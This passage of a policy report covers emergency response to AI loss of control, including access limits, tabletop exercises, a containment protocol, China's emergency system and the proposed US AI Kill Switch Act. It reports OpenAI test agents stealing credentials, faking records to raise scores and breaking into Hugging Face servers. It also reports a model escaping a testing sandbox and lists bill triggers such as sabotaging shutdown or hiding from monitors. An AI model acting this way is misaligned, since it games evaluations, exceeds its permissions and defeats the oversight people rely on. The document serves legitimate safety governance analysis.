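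Accidental and adversarial cases could also be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and faked records, as an adversary might, but they did so mainly to get a better test score. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, and acknowledges that the framework does not explain how responders would tell the difference. Until they can, the cautious course is to stop the system as quickly as a circuit breaker would, then check it as thoroughly as they would check an adversarial system before restarting it.

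### Limiting access beforehand

Limits on an AI system's access work even if nobody recognises the incident. Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend setting limits in three areas: the system's deployment context (its purpose and surroundings), its affordances (the resources through which it could affect the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those resources). Researchers still disagree about which capabilities lead to loss of control, but an organisation can already find out what its own systems are connected to.

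An army that uses AI to transcribe old documents runs much less risk than one that uses the same model for targeting. Stix and colleagues propose that an organisation first decide whether a use is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to other systems. It would then remove every affordance the task does not need, consider every action the remaining ones allow, and grant only the necessary permissions. It would also have to prepare for the system persuading its users to grant more permissions.

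Considering every possible action would have been useful at OpenAI, whose agents turned a service for downloading software into a message board.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will hold indefinitely, because competition rewards organisations that give AI more access. Eventually, they argue, some systems will have enough access and capability that a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction will be enough to cause a loss of control. Since nobody can rule out malfunctions forever, they consider it implausible that society would never face such an event.

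This argument depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and approaches certainty after that. But if better safeguards halved the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total risk over all future years would stay below 2%. The conclusion holds only if safeguards don't keep improving fast enough, which is possible but not inevitable.

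### Where officials got stuck

RAND has studied how officials might behave in a loss-of-control emergency through two-hour exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a cyber-crisis scenario that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

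In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

Participants got stuck on who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. But they found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face took such a measure in July 2026 when it cut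 network access without knowing who the attacker was.

Participants also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but did not know which ones, whether the government could do it, or what else would fail as a result. They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first. Some wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous devices, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In one run, they realised that the AI had probably compromised the communications they were counting on to coordinate the response.

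European officials faced a similar problem in a different scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake. It also had to rely on the company's account of the risks.

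In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost what leverage it had. Shamir and colleagues found that the officials argued over what kind of event it was instead of acting, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a national crisis. The scenario involved criminals rather than a rogue AI, but it exposed the same missing threshold that Somani and colleagues had identified a year earlier.

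These exercises are better evidence of what officials lack than of which responses would work. RAND wrote the scenario, decided that a rogue AI was to blame, and invited many of the participants because they already worked on AI or had an interest in it. Experts briefed the participants on the attack, so nobody had to detect it. The scenario also skipped a week between turns, so the results don't show how long a real decision would take. More participants would not fix these problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 people about an AI-generated virus, but the organisers also wrote that scenario.

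### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

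*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, graded all twelve frameworks that month against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. All scored poorly, between 8% and 35%. Most companies had not specified which capabilities would lead them to pause development. The grades cover only the documents, and a company may act better or worse than its document suggests.

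Most thresholds in the frameworks concern what a model can do rather than what it has done. Stix and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A company can use such a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but an engineer who finds agents scanning a network needs a rule based on what the agents have done. Google DeepMind came closer to such a rule in September 2025, when it extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

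Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic pledged in its 2023 policy not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge.

Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted their own work after the summer's incidents. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using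 each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Anthropic's six-week delay of a major training run will probably do little to slow AI overall. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, uses a model to estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay's value therefore depends mainly on what Anthropic fixes in that time. It also shows that a leading company will hold back a major training run without being ordered to and without an accident forcing it to. But postponing a run that has not begun is much easier than stopping a model that customers depend on, so the delay is weak evidence of how the company would handle an emergency.

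Drills would provide better evidence, and Somani and colleagues asked developers to hold them regularly, but published results of a company's loss-of-control drill are hard to find. The best public measurement comes from a real incident on July 19, when OpenAI took five hours and 34 minutes after an alert to make the first attempt to stop the tests.

### A composite protocol

The proposals, the exercises and the July incident together suggest the following sequence. The thirty-minute limit is OpenAI's, and companies and governments would have to set the other limits.

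1. **Limit access.** Before a system starts work, the organisation running it removes every connection and permission the task does not need, and names the people who may stop the system at any hour. Developers and deployers hold this authority today.
2. **Detect.** Monitoring software alerts a person on duty and stops the activity automatically if nobody responds. Developers control the monitoring of models on their own computers. For open-weight models, it is up to whoever runs each copy.
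3. **Pause.** The person on duty stops the activity within 30 minutes unless the alert proves false. On-call staff can do this only if their company has authorised them, as OpenAI now has for severe alerts.
4. **Isolate.** Responders cancel the system's credentials, disconnect affected machines and save the logs where the system can't alter them. Each company has authority over its own network, and a cloud provider can usually suspend a customer under its contract.
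5. **Warn.** The developer tells possible victims and the government what it knows, without waiting for proof of harm. In the first hours this is largely the developer's choice, because most reporting duties for AI incidents begin only after harm.
6. **Declare an emergency.** A designated official does so if weights have escaped or if the developer can't show by a fixed deadline that every copy has stopped. No agreed threshold assigns this decision to anyone today, so a government would have to rely on its general emergency powers.
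7. **Widen the containment.** Owners of data centres and networks disconnect more machines, beginning with the steps that are easiest to reverse, while essential services switch to their fallbacks. Owners can do this voluntarily. Governments' powers to compel them differ from country to country and are largely untested against AI.
8. **Search for copies.** Investigators check every place where the model ran or could have stored its weights. The developer can search its own systems, but investigators generally need the owner's consent or legal authority to search anyone else's.
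9. **Restart.** People who did not run the system confirm that the threat is gone, then let it return with fewer permissions and closer monitoring. Today the developer normally makes this decision alone.

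## China's emergency management system and crisis contact between governments

American and European planners have not yet settled who would declare an AI emergency, but China has settled that question for other disasters. It built its system, "One Plan, Three Systems", after the SARS epidemic of 2003, during which officials in Beijing hid the true number of cases. The plan assigns tasks in advance. The three systems are the institutions that command a response, the mechanisms they use to monitor, warn and report, and the law that gives the institutions their powers. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding.

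### How an emergency moves up the ranks

China's current national emergency plan dates from February 2025 (full text in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). It sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four grades by how severe and widespread the harm is. County governments lead the response to "general" events, city governments to "larger" ones, and provincial governments to "major" and "particularly major" ones. The central leadership can set up a national command for the worst. CGTN's *China's 4-tier emergency response system* (2025) describes a separate colour scale, from blue to red, for threats that have not yet struck. During a warning, local governments can already close areas and suspend production or transport. That power would be valuable in an AI emergency, since most Western reporting duties begin only after harm.

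An organisation that suffers an incident must act at once to contain it and report it truthfully to the local government. When local governments report to higher authorities, they may not delay, falsify or conceal information. They must immediately report any event that might become a major one, even if it does not yet meet the criteria for that grade.

These rules assume that an emergency has a location. Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs AI agents on servers in Guizhou, and the agents disrupt hospitals in four other provinces. Under the plan, the governments concerned act jointly or the next level above them takes command, which here means the central government. That would quickly settle who has authority, but only after someone had recognised that the problems in different provinces were part of the same event.

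### Where AI fits in

The 2025 plan mentions AI once, in a long list of things to monitor that also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual financial movements. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, but the wording alone doesn't support that conclusion. The plan doesn't include AI in its list of emergency types or give criteria for grading an AI incident. Officials would probably treat one as a cybersecurity incident, for which the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the response. If AI agents crashed a stock market, however, the event would fall under "social security" emergencies, which have separate grading rules.

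Several other rules matter for an AI emergency, but most of them are not binding.

| Rule | Status | Relevance to an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding | Public services that could influence opinion must register and pass a security assessment |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 | Binding | Covers monitoring and assessment of AI risks |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting measures (2025) | Binding | Network operators must report serious incidents within hours |
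| Basic security requirements for generative AI (2025) | Recommended standard | Tests for 31 risks and a way to respond quickly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | Makes preventing loss of control a principle |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI (2025) | Guidance | Ten categories of incident and four levels of severity |
| Guide to the secure use of AI (January 2026) | Draft guidance | Human takeover, return to an earlier version, emergency shutdown |
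| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Regulators' guidelines | Developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |

China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures took effect on November 1, 2025, according to CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). They give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. New York's RAISE Act will give AI developers 72 hours. But the Chinese deadlines help only if staff recognise an event as a cybersecurity incident, and they might not do so if AI agents were leaving each other messages on their developer's own network.

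The recommended standard is harder to classify, since Zhang and colleagues describe its tests as steps that providers must pass before offering a model to the public. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the standard, CSET analysts doubt that its stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

China's most explicit official account of losing control of AI is in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) summarises the 2025 version's scenario, in which an AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, then acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. Experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories contributed to the framework, and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) think it may become a foundation for later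 policy.

The emergency guidelines rank incidents partly by business losses and the importance of the affected services and data, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). An agent's escape might therefore rank low if the agent had not yet damaged anything.

The January 2026 draft from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, comes closest to a design for final human control. *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a general guide to using AI securely, includes the principle that final control over AI belongs to humans. Organisations would plan for a one-step human takeover, a return to an earlier version and an emergency shutdown. They would name one person with primary responsibility for safety, and should be able to switch to a backup after a serious incident. Machines that share a space with people would need a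 stop control that is easy to work by hand. Like the EU's Article 14, the draft sets no time limit for any of this.

China still has no general AI law. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the government was speeding up research into one.

### The four phases applied to advanced AI

Zhang and colleagues posted their paper in November 2025 and published it at a conference in June 2026. They propose that China require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to specific safeguards if its models reach certain levels of dangerous capability. They also suggest tasks for each phase of an emergency.

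| Phase | AI companies | Compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds and plan safeguards for each, share information about threats, open a reporting channel to the government | No separate task |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly for dangerous capabilities and watch for suspicious requests | Watch their computers for signs that an AI is copying itself |
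| Response and rescue | Fix the fault, restrict or suspend access inside and outside the company, report the incident | Restrict or suspend access to hardware |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame, revise safeguards, rehearse past incidents and near misses | Take part in the rehearsals |

For prevention, regulators would register a model only if its developer had a safety policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. The policy would need several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that the company planned its next safeguards before it needed them. Voluntary promises have produced little. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments had published a safety framework when the paper was written. A survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that only three of 13 Chinese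 developers had published results of risk evaluations.

Tying the duty to registration leaves a gap, because registration applies to services offered to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. A Chinese developer in the same position might not yet have had to register anything.

Early warning depends partly on compute providers, the companies that rent out chips. A developer may be unable to track a model that has left its network, but a provider could notice an unfamiliar customer starting hundreds of copies. In the response phase, the provider could cut those copies off without the developer's help. Zhang and colleagues do not specify how much evidence a provider needs before disconnecting a customer, who may also be running a hospital's software on the same machines.

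The paper is less useful for dealing with an emergency that has already begun. Zhang and colleagues write that they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. Their example of a company suspending access is Google's decision in February 2024 to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. The model did not resist, and users lost one feature.

### What central command gains and loses

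A central government can act very fast once its leaders decide to. On January 23, 2020, the authorities sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, about eight hours after announcing the lockdown.

The response to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, was slower but also shows clear authority. OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February, a government vulnerability database carried a warning that attackers might take it over. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data. Zhang and colleagues describe how central regulators restricted its use in state-owned firms and government agencies. The response took weeks, so it is poor evidence of how the same regulators would handle an agent already spreading by itself.

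Wuhan is also the best-known example of what goes wrong before the central government acts. Three weeks before the lockdown, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new illness. The mayor later said on state television that he had needed authorisation to disclose information.

In July 2021, the weather service in Zhengzhou issued five red rainstorm warnings, the highest level. The city activated its top emergency response only after the fifth, about 18 hours after the first. A State Council investigation later found that local officials had concealed 139 deaths and disappearances. Zhengzhou had a graded scale, a working alarm and officials with the authority to act, a combination that AI planners don't have anywhere. The officials still acted late, perhaps because they would have had to answer for shutting down the city if the storm had never come.

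Concealment was already illegal then, so repeating the ban in the 2025 plan will not remove the temptation to conceal. Under the same plan, investigators' findings can lead to punishment, and TC260's draft calls for records that help trace responsibility for serious AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues' proposal for investigations without blame fits badly with both documents. Fear of punishment gives people an additional reason to stay silent, although they also fail to pass on warnings when nobody threatens to punish them, as OpenAI's responders did before the July break-in.

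Outsiders can check little of this. News of the OpenClaw restrictions came from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results. The national plan calls for a first press conference within 24 hours, but in the most serious emergencies the Communist Party's propaganda department may help organise the release of information to the public.

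The system has also put more effort into responding to emergencies than preparing for them, according to a policy brief summarised in PreventionWeb's *The disaster and emergency management system in China*. In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the State Council promises a shift towards prevention. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) lists the plan's aims for workplace safety and disaster relief but does not mention AI.

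### When an incident crosses a border

The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. If a model did the same and reached another country's hospitals, no treaty specifically on AI emergencies would oblige either government to warn the other. Existing duties mostly require companies to report to their own regulators. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, for example, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

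Nuclear accidents are subject to a stricter rule. In 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Later that year, states agreed on a convention that requires them to notify others immediately of accidents that could spread significant radiation across borders.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a channel that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Their 2024 statement on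 nuclear weapons created no such contact.

On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has announced using the channel, and there is no public record of governments using any hotline for an AI emergency.

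Even if a crisis channel is well staffed, officials can share only what they know. China's measures give most operators four hours to report a major incident to the provincial regulator, which then has one hour to tell the national regulator. Beijing could therefore learn of an incident as late as five hours after its discovery without anyone breaking the law. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face took one action every 11 seconds on July 11. At that rate, they would take about 1,600 more actions during those five hours.

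Scientists from both countries want governments to cooperate on more than emergency calls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. They call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI and for ways to detect groups of agents acting together. They also made society's resilience to failures a separate research area because efforts to prevent harm had proved insufficient. The document sets research priorities, not policy, so it does not specify which officials should contact each other. In September 2024, an international group that included the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Xue Lan urged governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

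Older hotlines have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union opened theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Their leaders first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, partly to explain what their forces were doing. The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

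A government can refuse a call to show anger, and reporting an AI incident may feel like a confession. Regular contact between technical staff would reduce both problems, because a routine exchange carries less political meaning than a call between ministers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis.

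The content of an alert matters as much as the line of communication between governments. In RAND's exercises, American officials didn't know whether China or a rogue AI had attacked them, and a call from Beijing denying responsibility would not have settled the question. A list of the accounts and servers the AI agents were using would have been more useful, because American technicians could have checked and blocked them whether or not they believed the denial.

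## The AI Kill Switch Act: a federal power to order a shutdown in the United States

Even if governments warn each other about runaway AI agents, someone still needs the power to make the company shut them down. In the United States, no federal law written for AI gives officials that power. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain shutdown controls and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order their use.

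The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

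### The June 2026 export-control block

The government had already stopped two AI models without such a law. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told senior White House officials on June 12 about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. that day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it, on national security grounds, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

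The override was fast, with less than a day between Amazon's warning and the shutdown. But the conditions were easy, because neither model was acting on its own, and Anthropic could switch off the service and complied even though it disagreed. Officials also had little time to check the facts. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the government believed the jailbreak could enable a cyber weapon, while Anthropic called it a narrow vulnerability that regulators already knew about and that competing models shared. No independent technical standard existed for settling the dispute. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30 and users began to regain access the next day.

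### Which companies and which controls

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others as a service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The cybersecurity agency CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules and update both definitions every year.

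The revenue test is unclear about new models. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so if CISA applied the test to each model separately, the law would not cover it until 2028 at the earliest. But the text could also mean that a company that qualifies through an older model needs controls for all its large models, perhaps including unreleased ones. The cost test could weaken over time. If cloud prices halved and officials used the latest prices, a model that cost $150 million in computing to train would fall below the threshold without becoming any less capable.

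Covered companies would have to maintain four capabilities.

| Capability | What could keep running |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | Copies of the model on computers the company does not control |
| End users' access | The company's own agents |
| Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky | Everyone else's use |
| Shut the system down | Copies elsewhere; the bill does not explain how this differs from stopping inference |

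A company's choice of control matters. OpenAI's agents had no outside customers when they attacked Hugging Face, so stopping inference would have affected them but ending users' access would not have.

The bill does not set a maximum time for any of these controls to take effect or require companies to rehearse them, though CISA could add both requirements in its rules. A technical defect that puts a company in breach doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown control failed in an emergency because of a software error might therefore not be in violation if it fixed the error within that time.

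### Slowing a model down before stopping it

CISA must also consider requiring a graduated set of responses for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the model's inference, limiting users' access or giving the model less computing power. A company could also disable one capability, such as running code, suspend the model or, as a last resort, shut it down. The responses also include moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version.

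Throttling gives people more time to respond. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would have taken almost two minutes per action if they had run at a tenth of their July 11 speed. An earlier version of a model is a convenient fallback because customers' software already works with it, but it may share the fault if both versions were trained on the same data.

CISA only has to consider this framework, so it could decide against requiring it. It must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the rules. When the Secretary issues an order, the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That test covers the danger from the AI system but not the damage from stopping it. A sensible official would weigh both, and Fox News assumes the department must. The simplest improvement would be to repeat the infrastructure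 clause in the part of the bill on orders.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
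- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario occurs.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

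Fox News describes these thresholds as far above a routine software failure, but only the second kind of incident requires any harm. Suppose an insurance company's AI agent edits a settings file to get around a restriction and finish its work sooner. This unauthorised change to a safety restriction could make it a covered incident. The company could reply that finishing the work was the goal it intended and only the method was wrong. The Act's text doesn't settle which view is right, and many of the incidents AI companies have reported involved agents that pursued an assigned task by forbidden means.

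Triggers that don't depend on harm would let officials act the first time a deployed model hid something from its monitors, which is a clear advantage. But the same wording also covers trivial cases, and the proportionality requirement is the main protection against an excessive response to one.

### An order and its deadlines

The bill sets a deadline for some steps and leaves others open.

| Step | Who takes it | Deadline |
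|---|---|---|
| Report a covered incident | Company | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Determine that an incident has occurred | Secretary, through CISA's director, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | None |
| Preserve the weights and technical records, notify users, and confirm that the order has taken effect | Company | "As soon as practicable" |
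| Verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means | CISA | None |
| Ask the Secretary to reconsider | Company | 48 hours after the order |
| Answer that request | Secretary | Five days; no answer counts as a refusal |
| File for review in the federal appeals court in Washington | Company | 60 days after the order |

The company must confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", so the same loose deadline in effect applies to the shutdown itself. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order, and it is decided by the Secretary, who issued the order. If the order came at noon on a Monday, the company could file its request as late as noon on Wednesday, and the Secretary could take until noon the following Monday to answer. By then the model might have been offline for a week.

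A company has 60 days to file a challenge, but the court has no deadline for deciding it. The bill does not forbid a company from going to court on the first day and asking the judges to suspend the order. But an order has no expiry date, and the bill contains no test for lifting it. A company would have to negotiate its restart or win in court, whereas stock exchanges set the rules for resuming trading in advance.

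The reporting deadline is too long for a fast emergency. A company that noticed its model sabotaging a shutdown could wait 15 days to tell the department. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on Lieu's website. Both periods start only once someone notices the problem. The Kill Switch Act does not require companies to monitor their models, so a company that monitors less will have fewer incidents to report.

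Violations could lead to a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Before imposing a penalty, the department must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company that earns $500 million a year from a model, or about $1.4 million a day, the $20 million penalty would be ruinous. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in over $20 million a day, so its revenue would exceed even the maximum penalty. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

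### The June and July cases under the bill

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office wrote that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the Hugging Face break-in and the weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. But under the bill's current wording, the Secretary probably could not have issued an order in either case.

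There was no covered incident in June. Researchers had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused a disaster. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu describes a power to act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", which is wider than the power in the bill. If Congress wants officials to act on risk alone, it will have to change the bill, decide how much evidence they need and accept more false alarms.

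The July break-in is a harder case because it began in a test and continued on another company's servers. Fox News concludes that it would "probably not" have counted, since the agents were taking a structured cybersecurity test. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers. On that reading, the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to a controlled environment.

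It is also unclear whether the bill covers the models the agents ran on. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude that model. Under the wider reading, a company's older products would bring all its large models under the law, including this one.

The mismatch may be due to timing, since the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. There is also a good reason to exclude tests, because researchers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in them, and companies might test less if every simulated act of sabotage counted as an incident. A narrower exclusion could cover a test only while its effects stay inside the controlled environment, without discouraging testing.

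Even if the break-in had counted, a federal order would have come too late to prevent the theft, because OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. The bill's audit requirement might have been more useful, since OpenAI overlooked one version of the research model when it first shut the model down.

### Objections to a government shutdown power

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, and when its use would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill does settle who decides. It is less clear about what gets shut off, because an order may include any of the four capabilities but is not expressly limited to them. It is weakest on when an order is justified, because the Secretary must determine that an incident occurred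 but the bill sets no standard of proof.

That vagueness would be most dangerous if the government wanted to punish a company. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes the June block as a new instrument of state power that officials can use immediately and unilaterally. Small Wars Journal points to open political hostility towards Anthropic at the time, and adds that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should have such a power, with guardrails against arbitrary use.

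The AI Kill Switch Act places some checks on the Secretary, who must consult two other senior officials, report each order to Congress and defend it in court if the company sues. But consulting officials who serve the same president is a weak check, and the report to Congress has no deadline. The bill also exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information laws, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified. Requiring an order to lapse after a week or two unless a judge extends it would deter abuse more than the current checks do, and still let officials act immediately.

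Lieu replies that the government already has a shutdown power, but a worse one. He argues that in June it had to improvise with the Commerce Department's export powers, which had no defined risk thresholds and offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he says. The June case supports his point about the lack of intermediate options. But his bill does not repeal the export powers, so officials who found the bill's conditions inconvenient could use those powers again.

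Much of the harm from a shutdown would fall on customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises concerns about continuity for businesses that depend on a covered model, and Fox News adds hospitals, government agencies and cybersecurity teams. Cybersecurity teams might need the model to deal with the emergency that led to the order. The sponsors' answer is a graduated response, in which officials restrict a model first and shut it down only if nothing less will work. This helps only if customers have a backup, and the bill neither requires them to have one nor compensates them. Companies must notify users of an order "to the extent practicable", so users may not hear of it until after the service has stopped.

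Lieu compares the power to recalls of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison fits the principle that the government may remove a dangerous product from the market, but shutting down an AI model could be more disruptive than throwing away a toy, because thousands of other services may depend on the model.

Open-weight models are largely beyond the bill's reach because, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Transformer notes that Chinese laboratories released two comparable models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in the week of the June block. Shutting down one American model may therefore not remove the capability that worried officials. In an interview reported on his office's website in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu acknowledged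 that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem", and left open whether they might later become part of an alert system. An order could perhaps still stop a large company from offering such a model as a service, but it would not stop the company's customers from running their own copies.

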